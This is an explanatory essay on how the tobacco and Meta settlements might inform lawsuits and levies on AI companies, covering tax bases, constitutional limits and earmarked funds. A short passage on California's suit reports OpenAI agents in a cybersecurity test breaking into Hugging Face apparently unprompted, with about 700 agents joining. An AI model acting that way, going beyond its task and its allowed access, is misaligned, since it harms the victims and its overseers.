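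Limits on the product, rather than a price, are supposed to reduce use. Meta must set a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers across Facebook and Instagram, block access between midnight and 6 a.m., and let only parents lift these defaults. As with the marketing restrictions in the tobacco settlement, companies can adapt to whatever the rules measure. The two-hour limit excludes messaging and videos of 22 minutes or more, so a teenager who has used it up on short clips can keep watching long ones. The rules also permit some errors in age checks. Within a year, commercially available methods may mistake up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and up to 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults.

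Meta's press release promised an independent research foundation that would receive data from users who consent, but PPC Land found no such foundation in the executed agreement, the consent judgment or the exhibits. An independent auditor will report to the states, but the public will see only summaries without proprietary material, whereas the tobacco companies had to publish their internal documents. The agreement lists permitted uses for the money but mostly leaves the choice to each state.

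### What the states gain from pursuing Meta's rivals

Tobacco payments fall when people stop smoking, which gives states a financial stake in cigarette sales. The guaranteed part of the Meta settlement creates no such stake in Instagram, because a state receives the same instalment even if every teenager leaves. The contingent part pays states for extending the restrictions to other companies. PPC Land considers these incentives better aligned than those of the tobacco settlement, since the states earn more by regulating more.

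The tobacco agreement allowed cuts to states' payments if they did not restrain companies outside the deal, whereas the Meta agreement offers states a bonus for bringing other companies in. Meta has good reason to offer the bonus because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said that "this framework will only work if all our peers join us."

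Keller describes the arrangement as a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors, and knows of no precedent for it. An attorney general deciding whether to sue TikTok or YouTube now has to weigh a share of $5 billion that is unrelated to the strength of the evidence against them. Their competitor Meta is also in effect helping to write the rules for the whole industry, which Calvert notes some critics call "regulatory capture via litigation". Meta would pay more if its rivals joined, but it might find equal rules worth the price.

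The bonus could also distort negotiations. If two of the three rivals had signed, the third could ask for easier terms, and the states would have reason to agree because its signature would release billions of dollars. The requirement that duties be equivalent limits how much the states can concede. PPC Land also describes a parity clause, under which a softer deal with a rival would loosen Meta's duties to match.

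TikTok copied the bonus in its September 2026 settlement with Alabama, which had been due to take the company to trial that month. Alabama receives $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Keller finds TikTok's product commitments weak compared with Meta's, although some of the language is identical. The bonus gives Alabama a reason to encourage other states to accept a deal that may protect their children less than Meta's does.

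### The suits against AI companies

Florida sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the central charge is that OpenAI deceptively presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private suits make similar allegations. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

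These harms fall on users and their families, and the deception claim does not depend on what a state has spent treating them. Mississippi, by contrast, based its 1994 tobacco claim on its Medicaid bills. The OpenAI suits more closely resemble the Meta case, in which the states sought penalties.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, concerns a different kind of harm. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". Alabama had opened an investigation in August to learn what allowed the model to hack another company "unprompted", according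 to *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

In early December 2026, Florida's suit was about six months old, the October suits were less than two months old, and California's was less than three weeks old. The states' case against Meta took almost three years to reach trial. At that pace, a jury would hear the October cases in the summer of 2029.

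### What the suits would have to show

The Meta case produced a large payment without an agreed measure of what the product had cost the public. Consumer protection laws often set a penalty for each violation. California's Unfair Competition Law, one of the laws the state used against Meta, allows up to $2,500 per violation, so a million violations could cost a company $2.5 billion. Four states could therefore ask for $200 billion without calculating medical costs. The same method could work against OpenAI, but the resulting sum would reflect the number of violations and the strength of each side's bargaining position, not how much money a fund needs to treat the people harmed.

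To claim reimbursement as the tobacco states did, a state would have to estimate the extra illness that chatbots cause. Suppose it spends $500 million a year on mental health care for young people, 40% of them use chatbots, and users fall ill 10% more often than similar non-users. Chatbots would then account for about 4% of the cases, or $19 million of the cost. If the true increase were 20%, the figure would be $37 million, and if there were no increase, the state would have no claim.

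Small differences like these are hard to establish. Young people who are already unhappy may turn to chatbots more often, which would make users look sicker even if the chatbots had no effect on them. PPC Land similarly notes that the evidence of harm from social media is correlational and that researchers dispute the size of the effect. Lung cancer is many times more common in smokers than in nonsmokers, so this kind of error mattered much less to the tobacco claims.

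A reimbursement claim also needs a wrongful act that caused the cost, and a defective design is the most natural candidate. The states suing Meta could point to features that work the same way whatever a user is viewing, such as nighttime notifications or like counts. With a chatbot, the alleged harm often comes from the words themselves, so a state would have to show that a design choice made harmful answers more likely, such as training the model to agree with users or failing to make it end conversations about suicide. Models also change often, so a defect proven in one version may be absent from the next.

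Focusing on design also helps plaintiffs get past the companies' legal defences. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post, but it fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the answers. OpenAI could argue that the answers are speech, which the First Amendment protects. Courts have not settled that question, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a private suit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

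Deception claims largely avoid both defences because they concern what the company said about its product, and the Constitution gives little protection to misleading commercial statements. They are therefore the claims most likely to survive in court, but they are also the least connected to a measured public cost.

A settlement can avoid the speech question. Keller argues that private deals let governments obtain results that would be unconstitutional if a law required them, and that the public, including the children affected, has no real chance to challenge the deals. The tobacco companies likewise agreed by contract to advertising limits that they might have defeated in court. The speech defence still affects the settlement amount, because a company that expects to win on appeal will offer less.

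California's case over the break-in has fewer of these problems, because breaking into a computer system is conduct that investigators can trace. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. However, the direct victim was a single company that can bring its own claim. A penalty would punish OpenAI for the incident, but there is no yearly public expense for it to reimburse.

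Yearly payments also require a company that lasts. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds are still paying 28 years after they signed the tobacco settlement. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot platform Character.AI, was in Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court-supervised reorganisation, by October 2026. A group of attorneys general filed a notice reserving their rights in the case and raised concerns about the company's safety practices and its handling of sensitive consumer information, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office (*Tennessee Attorney General Fights to Protect Children and Consumers in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In a bankruptcy, states may have to compete with other creditors for the money that is left.

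## What a levy on AI could be charged on

A levy could be charged on many measurable features of AI, but none rises and falls roughly in step with harm, as cigarette sales do. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from water fees for data centres to a tax on robotaxis. Six bases are worth comparing for a compensation fund. Using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, is one way to avoid levies on several of them.

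| Base | Who would file and pay | What shows the amount | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Company that runs the model or sells access to it | Billing records and server logs | Running an open-weight model privately |
| Revenue from AI services | Seller | Company accounts | Free products; bundling AI into other software |
| Users | Company behind the app or website | Account and location records | Use without an account |
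| Electricity or computing power | Data centre operator | Utility meters and invoices | Computing abroad |
| Chips | Manufacturer, importer or buyer | Sales and customs records | Installing the chips abroad |
| Training runs | Developer | The developer's own computing records | Staying just below a size threshold |

### Tokens

Tokens look the most like cigarette packs. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, pointed out in The American Prospect that AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. A tax office could start from the same records. But each developer decides how its models split text into tokens, so two models can count the same page differently. A fixed charge per token would reward a company for splitting text into bigger pieces, but a charge on the tokens' value would avoid this problem.

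A more serious weakness is that equal numbers of tokens can carry very different risks. An accounting firm might have a model read 1,000 invoices of 1,000 tokens each, or 1 million tokens in all. A depressed 15-year-old who has 100 exchanges with a chatbot in one evening can use about as many. Each exchange adds about 200 tokens, and the model processes the whole conversation again before every reply, so a reply takes about 10,000 tokens on average.

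The risks in this example are invented but plausible. If the invoices have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a $100 mistake, their expected harm is one cent. If the conversation has a one in a million chance of contributing to a death, and the government values a life at $10 million, its expected harm is $10. If 99 of every 100 such batches are invoices, the average expected harm is about 11 cents per million tokens. A levy at that rate would raise enough to cover all the expected harm, but it would charge the accounting firm 11 times the harm it is expected to cause and the chatbot company only about 1%. The chatbot company would therefore have almost no financial reason to make the conversation safer.

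Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced in August 2026, would tax companies that develop large AI models or sell access to them. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), the tax would start at 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever is higher. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%. PRIA's summary for households, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, specifies the U-4 rate, which includes people who have given up looking for work. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt.

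Each calculation partly makes up for what the other misses. A company might process tokens worth $10 billion at market prices but take in only $4 billion, because it gives many of them away. It would owe $120 million based on revenue or $200 million based on tokens, and would pay the larger amount. At the starting rates, the token calculation produces the larger bill whenever the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue.

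This works only if the law counts tokens that the company gives away. PRIA describes the base as tokens processed, and the official title of U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) refers to a tax on "token usage". The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) instead describes a tax on the tokens companies sell, which would leave out free chatbots. Even if free tokens count, someone has to estimate what they are worth.

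Open-weight models have no seller to meter their use. Under the bill, a company that deploys one would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. That rule suits a levy aimed at job losses, but it would not cover someone who runs a model at home to make fake intimate pictures of a classmate. A fund that compensated the classmate would have to take the money from other companies.

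### Revenue

Revenue is the easiest base to audit, since companies already report it to tax offices and shareholders. Companies would also owe a revenue levy in years when they make a loss. This matters for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out in *Sharing the Algorithm* that excises also apply to tax-exempt organisations.

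Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, has suggested a levy of 1% to 1.5% on AI companies' revenue in Europe to support creators. Since 2022, Maryland has taxed a related base, large companies' revenue from digital advertising in the state, at 2.5% to 10%. The tax therefore applies even to platforms that charge their users nothing.

Bundling is the main way to shrink a revenue base. If an office software package costs $25 a month without an AI assistant and $30 with one, a tax office can treat the extra $5 as AI revenue. Once the seller withdraws the cheaper version, the tax office has no price to compare. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act offers a drastic answer, a one-time tax that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI so that the tax fell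 only on the AI part, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

Faivre and Cen suggest a lighter approach, which is to tax companies that market their products as AI. This would give companies less reason to exaggerate their use of AI. But a company could avoid the tax by selling the same product without advertising it as AI, particularly if its customers already expected AI in their software.

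A levy on revenue would be poorly matched to harm. Most revenue comes from subscribers and business customers, so a free user in a crisis adds little or nothing to what the company owes. A company that starts charging for a safer version of its chatbot would pay more than one that gives away a dangerous chatbot.

### Users

A charge per user covers free products directly. Chicago's 2026 budget introduced one for social media companies, at 50 cents a month for each user in the city beyond the first 100,000. A platform with 1.1 million users there would owe $500,000 a month, or $6 million a year.

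Companies can count their users fairly well, though some people have several accounts and others use a service without one. The city also has to rely on the company's data about users' locations. The charge is only weakly linked to harm because a company pays the same 50 cents for someone who logs in once a month as for someone who spends five hours a day on the service. It therefore gives the company no reason to discourage heavy use. A city could charge more for minors, who are the focus of most of the lawsuits, but a company would then save money whenever it mistook a child for an adult.

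### Electricity, computing power and chips

A levy could be charged on electricity, which is already metered. It would cover training, free chatbots and companies' internal use of AI, all of which a levy on sales can miss. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen. In Congress, Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed a charge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies taxable use of 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

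An electricity levy matches one kind of harm well, because data centres can raise power bills for people living nearby and a bigger user generally puts more strain on the grid. Faivre and Cen explain that utilities build for the demand they expect, and that households may have to share the cost if data centres then use less. A tax on electricity used would encourage efficiency, while a tax on reserved capacity would encourage companies to predict their needs more accurately. Ohio's regulator addressed inaccurate predictions without a tax, by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

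For other harms, electricity meters are nearly useless because their readings don't show whether the power was used for AI or video streaming, or for a hospital's scans or a fraudster's fake voices. A tax on electricity also gives companies a reason to make chatbots use less power, which would not help a user whom a chatbot had encouraged to hurt himself.

Senator Ron Wyden has proposed charging operators of US data centres a "low single-digit" percentage of their gross receipts, meaning everything they earn before costs (Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, 2026). Small local operators and ordinary corporate IT departments would be exempt, and most operators would pay less on centres with equipment from before 2024.

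Many of the biggest data centres serve their owners, so they may have no outside sales to tax. For the largest operators and customers, the staff would therefore set a minimum equal to the centre's costs plus a profit margin, and tax that minimum if it exceeded actual receipts. If a company spent $2 billion a year on a data centre and charged its own AI division only $1 billion, a 20% margin would make the minimum $2.4 billion. A 3% tax would then raise $72 million instead of $30 million.

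A tax on gross receipts takes no account of costs. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax*, warns that it could push data centres' tax rates above 100%. This could happen to an operator with thin margins. If it takes in $100 million and spends $97.5 million, a 3% tax costs it $3 million, which is more than its $2.5 million profit. An operator whose profit is 30% of its receipts would lose a tenth of that profit.

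Operators could also build abroad. Leddy quotes Tax Foundation analysts who warn that Wyden's plan and a similar Senate bill could drive investment overseas because neither covers data centres outside the United States. The committee staff left the treatment of foreign centres open, although they would tax services that centres in space provide to US customers. Faivre and Cen note that consumption is harder to move than servers. A levy on sales to American customers could apply wherever the computing took place. Many governments already collect sales taxes on foreign digital services through the seller.

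Like cigarettes, chips are countable units sold by a few large manufacturers. A chip levy would also bring in money before any harm occurred, which would help a fund facing late claims. But owners can use a chip for years for whatever they choose, so a levy charged at sale could not distinguish chips that will forecast storms from chips that will write phishing emails. Chips in foreign data centres can also serve American users without passing through US customs.

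### Training runs

A levy on training would apply once, when a developer builds a model. Regulators already use the number of calculations in a training run to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny, so they could charge by the same measure. But Faivre and Cen consider such thresholds brittle because developers can rearrange their work to stay below them. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, add that the levy's base shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

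The amount of computing used to train a model is also a poor guide to its later use, since ten thousand people or a billion may use it. It is a better guide to the cost of oversight, because each new large model needs safety testing. Faivre and Cen note that the US Food and Drug Administration already pays for part of its tobacco regulation with fees from the companies it regulates. They also warn that a tax on every form of training would discourage smaller companies from adapting models to their own needs, which is often beneficial.

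Creators' claims need a different measure of training because they depend on whose work the developer used. Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe a proposal by the legal scholars Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun for a levy triggered by the use of certain datasets or by the number of answers a product gives. The proposal is modelled on a US levy on digital audio recorders and would require copyright owners to come forward and document the unauthorised copying. Bearer-Friend and Polcz object that most of the training material came from ordinary people posting on sites such as Reddit and YouTube, who never registered a copyright and would receive nothing.

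### Matching the base to the harm

Faivre and Cen match each harm to the tax base most closely related to it. For pressure on local power and water, they suggest an excise on kilowatt-hours or gallons. For lost jobs, they consider a tax on companies' use of AI services, which would make replacing a worker slightly more expensive, or a tax on AI profits above a threshold. For the dangers of very large models, such as weapons development or misinformation that nobody can trace to one product, they suggest a tax on unusually high profits, which would reach the companies that gain most from building these models but would treat good and bad uses alike.

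Their general rule is that a base close to the harmful activity suits a levy meant to discourage it, while revenue or profit suits a levy meant to share gains or pay for oversight. A compensation fund mainly needs money, so by this rule revenue is a reasonable base, despite its weak link to harm. Adding a token-based calculation would extend the levy to free products.

A levy charged on a stand-in for harm can misprice individual cases. Faivre and Cen's clearest example is water. Using a gallon does more damage in a dry region than in a wet one, so a uniform charge is too low in the dry region and too high in the wet one. Design details can also change behaviour in unexpected ways. A tax credit based on the total AI companies paid creators would encourage a few large licensing deals, while one based on the number of creators paid would encourage many small payments.

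Discounts could restore some of the missing incentive. Faivre and Cen suggest lower rates for companies whose models do well on public tests of safety, fairness or privacy, though they warn that a company might pass the tests without reducing the risk. In the earlier example, the chatbot company might pay less if its product handled conversations about suicide well. The discount would have to be large to matter, because the levy on that evening's conversation was only 11 cents.

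Faivre and Cen doubt that governments should tax some harms at all, because a price on discrimination or loss of privacy might suggest that a company may cause as much of either as it can afford. This objection is strong against a levy that replaces a ban, but weaker against one that compensates victims while the conduct stays illegal, since the company still faces the ordinary penalties.

### What the money would pay for

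| Levy | Status | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | House bill | Public jobs, including child care, housing and infrastructure, and some training |
| Wyden's data centre excise | Staff proposal | Undecided; priority for people hurt by economic change from AI |
| Salinas's electricity excise | House bill | Could support public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste clean-up and infrastructure |
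| Sanders's tax on stock | Senate bill | Yearly payments to Americans, initially about $1,000 each |
| Mensch's revenue levy | Suggestion | Creators |
| Chicago's charge per user | Enacted | Mental health services |
| Maryland's advertising tax | Enacted | Schools |

None of these levies would pay people for injuries caused by an AI product. Chicago's comes closest to paying for a harm, although the city does not need to show that social media made any particular resident ill. Mensch's would address a loss that creators attribute to AI, but by supporting culture rather than paying damages for individual works. The rest, such as Dario Amodei's 3% tax on AI revenue, have other aims. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, reported that Amodei had also suggested taxing "relevant companies", or raising the tax on capital gains, to fund a universal basic income if AI permanently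 reduced the demand for workers.

In response to Wyden, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) has suggested a levy closer to compensation. It would tax data centres' energy use and spend part of the revenue on lowering electricity bills for low- and moderate-income households. Operators that cut residential rates by at least 1% could receive an adjustment to their tax. Because the levy, the harm and the payment all involve electricity, the government would not need to trace a household's higher bill to one data centre.

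### Free products and useful ones

Cigarette makers responded to the 1998 settlement by raising prices, but most social media platforms have no price to raise, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026) points out. A levy on a free product can still change how much people use it, because the company can limit what it gives away. Suppose a free chatbot user costs a company $5.00 a month in computing and brings in $5.05 from advertising. A 2% levy on tokens worth $5.00 adds 10 cents, so the company loses 5 cents a month on that user. It might show more advertisements, limit the number of messages or switch the user to a cheaper model, which might be worse at recognising a user in distress.

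The company could instead recover the money from paying customers, many of them businesses. Gordon and Patel point out that the cost of a token tax would then spread through the economy, because businesses use AI to make other things. A hospital that uses AI to write up patient notes would help finance a fund for harms done by companion chatbots. The tax would also fall on productive and wasteful uses alike. A cigarette tax has less of this problem, since few people smoke to produce something of value to others.

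The loss from a levy depends heavily on its rate. Suppose customers buy $100 billion of AI services, pay the whole levy in higher prices, and cut their use by 1% for each 1% rise in price. A 2% levy would raise nearly $2 billion and eliminate use worth only about $20 million more to customers than it cost to provide. A 20% levy would raise about $16 billion, but the loss would be a hundred times as large, about $2 billion. These figures leave out two concerns that are more worrying at 20% than at 2%. One is the loss of benefits to other people, such as a medical discovery that a taxed laboratory never makes. The other is competition from abroad, where a high tax could put American companies at a disadvantage, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge.

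### What US law allows

Congress has broad power to impose excises under Article I of the Constitution. A one-time tax payable in stock is more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who propose such a tax, expect opponents to argue that it takes private property without compensation and that it is a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

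The Internet Tax Freedom Act, a 1998 federal law that Congress made permanent in 2016, also limits what states and cities can tax. It prohibits them from taxing internet access and from imposing taxes that discriminate against electronic commerce, meaning taxes that fall on an online transaction but not on a similar one offline. Companies have used this argument against Maryland's advertising tax because the state does not tax billboards or newspaper advertisements in the same way. A Maryland judge agreed in 2022, but the state's highest court threw out the ruling the next year on procedural grounds. A state levy on chatbots would raise a similar dispute over whether the offline equivalent of a chatbot is a book, a tutor or a therapist. Congress could avoid the problem because the Act does not restrict federal taxes.

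Maryland also tried to stop companies from listing the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills. A federal appeals court ruled that provision unconstitutional in August 2025, according to a news item published alongside Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill*. So governments that want companies to absorb a levy cannot easily stop them from telling customers about it.

The First Amendment restricts federal, state and local taxes. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that applied only to publications and exempted the first $100,000 of supplies each year, so that a few large newspapers paid nearly all of it. In 1991 the Court allowed Arkansas to apply its general sales tax to cable television, although newspapers were exempt, because the tax was broad and did not depend on what the channels broadcast. A levy on only a handful of chatbot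 companies would look more like Minnesota's tax if courts decide that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, while a levy on all commercial computing would look more like Arkansas's.

A levy that closely tracked the harms alleged against OpenAI would charge more for conversations about suicide or medical advice, but courts are very suspicious of taxes that depend on the subject of speech. A legislature might do better to set higher rates for chatbot features, such as remembering what users confide or sending messages to draw them back, whatever the conversation is about. Courts have not yet decided whether such a tax would be constitutional.

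## Whether earmarked money reaches its purpose

Legislators can reserve a levy's revenue for treating or tracking harm from AI in several ways, some of which later legislators can undo much more easily than others. The weakest is a list of permitted uses, which allows officials to spend the money on those uses but doesn't require them to. A statute can instead fix a share, such as half the revenue for treatment, but the same legislature can change that share the next year by an ordinary vote.

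A trust fund keeps money apart from the rest of the budget, so anyone can see the balance, but it does not require the money to be spent. The US Crime Victims Fund collects federal criminal fines and pays for services such as shelters and counselling. Congress caps annual spending from the fund, and the cap fell from about $4.4 billion in 2018 to under $1.4 billion in 2024, partly because fewer fines were coming in.

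Rules set by voters or a constitution are the hardest to change. California's legislature can amend Proposition 99, a tobacco tax that voters passed in 1988, only by a four-fifths vote in both houses and only in ways consistent with the measure's purposes.

Specialists in health finance also distinguish soft earmarks from hard ones. Money under a soft earmark passes through the ordinary budget, where the legislature approves the spending each year, while money under a hard earmark goes straight to a fund outside that process. At least 54 countries earmark taxes on unhealthy products for health, according to *Should health tax revenue be earmarked?* (2026), a primer from the public health organisation Resolve to Save Lives. The University of Cape Town counts 37 countries that earmark tobacco taxes, 28 of them for health.

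### Fungibility

Even a perfectly enforced earmark can leave spending on its purpose almost unchanged, because money is fungible. Suppose a state spends $100 million a year of general revenue on mental health care for young people, and a new AI levy brings in $40 million reserved for the same purpose. If the legislature then cuts its own contribution to $70 million, total spending rises by only $10 million, to $110 million, and the other $30 million is free for roads or tax cuts. Auditors would still find that every levy dollar went to mental health care.

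An earmark forces spending up only when it is larger than what the legislature would have spent anyway. In the example, $40 million is well below the $100 million the state was already spending, so the law does not force the state to spend more. If the levy paid for something the state did not fund at all, such as a register of AI incidents, there would be no existing funding to withdraw and the whole $40 million would be new spending.

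State lotteries give the best evidence on how far legislatures use this freedom, because some states reserve the profits for schools and others do not. Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, found that 50 to 70 cents of each earmarked dollar reached local school districts. In states without an earmark, each dollar of profit raised school funding by about 30 cents. The earmark itself therefore added 20 to 40 cents per dollar. *Does Earmarking Matter?*, a paper from Stanford's economic policy institute, puts the difference at 36 cents. Standard theory predicts no difference, since states spend far more on schools than lotteries bring in. Legislators may be worried that voters will notice if the money goes elsewhere.

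Other earmarks have done worse. The Mercatus Center, a research institute that favours free markets, examined 15 kinds of state earmark and found that only four clearly raised spending on the intended purpose. Most of the others raised spending on something else. Earmarks can also change who benefits. *Supplement or Supplant?* (Bell, Wehde and Stucky) found that lottery money for higher education was associated with slightly higher total funding and much more merit-based aid, but less aid for students in financial need.

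A law can require the state to keep up its own spending, but such rules weaken with time. If the state in the example must keep contributing $100 million and prices rise 3% a year, its contribution will buy about a quarter less after ten years. Legislators can also say that they would have cut the budget anyway, and nobody can observe the budget they would have passed without the levy.

### The tobacco record

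US states will collect $21.7 billion from the 1998 settlement and tobacco taxes in the 2026 fiscal year. They are putting $728.6 million of it, or 3.4%, into programmes to prevent smoking or help people quit. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, that is $36.2 million less than the year before and 22% of what the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends. Meeting the recommendation in full would take about 15% of the revenue. Only Maine meets it, and 17 states spend less than a tenth of the recommended amount.

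States did not misspend all of the other 96.6%. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that from fiscal year 2000 through 2005 states allocated 30% of their settlement money to health care, including Medicaid, and 22.9% to budget shortfalls. In 2004, when many state budgets were still weak after a recession, about 44% went to shortfalls. A state could also defend spending the money on anything, because it had sued to recover Medicaid costs that its general budget had already paid. That defence does not cover future illnesses, because a state that spends each payment as it arrives sets nothing aside to treat them.

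Many states took cash up front instead of waiting for the yearly settlement payments. A state or city would set up a separate corporation and sell it the right to future payments. The corporation bought that right with money raised by selling bonds, then repaid the bonds as the cigarette companies paid. If cigarette sales fell below forecast, investors bore the loss because they had no claim on taxes.

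In 1999, New York City became the first to sell bonds backed by its tobacco-settlement payments. It was close to its constitutional debt limit, and the corporation it created to issue the bonds could borrow outside that limit. The New York City Comptroller's *Up in Smoke* lists how 13 states and the District of Columbia used their bond money. Ten of the 14 spent at least some of it on budget relief. Ohio built schools, while Louisiana and South Carolina set up endowments. New Jersey raised $3.5 billion in 2002 and 2003 to fill gaps in its budget. "We basically burned it all in two years," David Rousseau, a deputy state treasurer at the time, told ProPublica for *How Wall Street Tobacco Deals Left States With Billions in Toxic Debt*.

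ProPublica found that by 2014 investors had a claim on at least one of every three settlement dollars. Some of the bonds were very expensive because they required no payment for decades while interest accumulated. At 7.25% a year, a debt of $100 left unpaid for 40 years grows to about $1,640. Nine states, the District of Columbia, three territories and several counties raised $3 billion from such bonds and promised to repay $64 billion. Ohio received $319 million and promised to repay $6.6 billion.

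The forecasts behind the bonds assumed that cigarette sales would fall about half as fast as they did up to 2014, and sales have since fallen much faster. In June 2026 the corporation that Nassau County, on Long Island, set up to issue its bonds missed a $36 million payment. It was the first default in this market, according to The Star's *Default shakes a US$80bil corner of Muni Market* (2026). After a default, bondholders keep their right to later settlement payments, so the government that sold the bonds may wait years to receive any again.

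A legislature could forbid an AI fund from selling its future revenue. Without that rule, a governor facing a deficit could sell that revenue and spend in one year the money meant for people who fall ill 15 years later.

### What the Meta agreement allows

The ten yearly instalments that Meta owes come with a list of suggested uses, including suicide and crisis hotlines, after-school programmes, mental health programmes for young people, digital literacy counsellors, phone-free school zones and training for doctors on body dysmorphia. States may choose from the list and may also use some of the money for legal costs. Most of the money will go to state consumer protection funds, according to *Meta settlement to fund states' consumer protection efforts* (Hughes, 2026).

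South Carolina is guaranteed at least $247 million from the Meta settlement. The money goes into funds for consumer protection enforcement, education, litigation or aid, and the attorney general spends it at his "sole discretion", according to News From The States' *SC to receive upwards of $247M in Meta settlement* (2026). Brandon Guffey, a state legislator whose 17-year-old son killed himself after a man extorted him through Instagram, wants the money spent on mental health care for teenagers, but the agreement doesn't require that. Minnesota's share will sit in the general fund until the legislature decides how to spend it, according to News From The States. Massachusetts has more specific plans for its $366 million, including youth crisis services and support for phone-free schools, but part of the money will go to the state's general fund, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's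 Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta*.

Money in a consumer protection fund can still pay for investigators and lawyers, and therefore for the next lawsuit against a technology company. But it does not directly help a family looking for a therapist.

### Schemes with tighter rules

Several governments have tied the money down more firmly.

| Scheme | What is charged | Approximate sum | Rule on spending |
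|---|---|---|---|
| California tobacco taxes, 1988 and 2016 | 25 cents a pack, then a further $2 | Over $1 billion a year when the 2016 tax began | Voters fixed shares for health care, prevention and research |
| Thailand, 2001 | Surcharge of 2% on tobacco and alcohol excises | $130 million a year | All of it goes to a health promotion foundation |
| Philippines, 2012 | Higher tobacco and alcohol excises | $1.2 billion extra in the first year | About 85% of the increase for health |
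| Britain, 2025 | 0.1% to 1.1% of what gambling companies keep after paying winnings | £100 million a year expected | 50% treatment, 30% prevention, 20% research |
| US opioid settlements, from 2021 | Payments by drug makers, distributors and pharmacies | Over $50 billion in total | At least 85% of the largest deals for treating and preventing addiction |
| Colorado, 2025 | 6.5% of gun and ammunition sales | $39 million a year expected | First $30 million for services to crime victims |

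California's Proposition 99 reserved a fifth of its revenue for health education. Within a few years, in the early 1990s, the legislature moved some of that money into medical care for poor patients. Health groups had grounds to sue because the measure reserved a set share for health education instead of only listing it as a permitted use. They sued and won, and the state restored the money.

The economists Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller compared California with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier cigarette sales had followed the same path. They estimated that by 2000 Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person each year than they would have without Proposition 99. That estimate combines the effects of the higher price, the advertising and the quitting services, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the spending.

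Even though voters approved the 2016 tax, the state could use its revenue to replace general budget money. Doctors and dentists had campaigned for the tax because they expected it to raise the low fees they received from Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme. Governor Jerry Brown instead proposed using the money for ordinary growth in Medi-Cal's costs, which the general budget would otherwise have covered. In the final 2017 budget, the legislature set aside up to $546 million for higher payments to providers, less than half of that year's revenue from the tax.

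Thailand's foundation has kept its surcharge for more than two decades, with independent audits and a high-level board. The smoking rate fell from 22.5% in 2001 to 18.2% in 2014, according to Resolve to Save Lives, but cigarette taxes also rose over those years. The surcharge may have survived partly because the foundation's income equals only about 0.9% of government health spending, so a finance minister would gain little by taking it.

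The Philippine scheme was far larger. About 80% of the health money paid insurance premiums for poorer people, and resources for health roughly tripled between 2013 and 2018. More than 15 million previously uninsured families gained cover. The earmark is soft, so the legislature approves the health department's programme each year. Later laws based the earmark on total revenue instead of the increase in revenue, and it now takes half the revenue from cigarettes and all of it from alcohol and vaping products. Even so, in 2024 the finance department ordered the national insurer, PhilHealth, to hand over 89.9 billion pesos of unspent money, and Congress gave PhilHealth no subsidy in the 2025 budget. The Supreme Court halted the transfers after PhilHealth had handed over 60 billion pesos, and later ordered the government to return the money.

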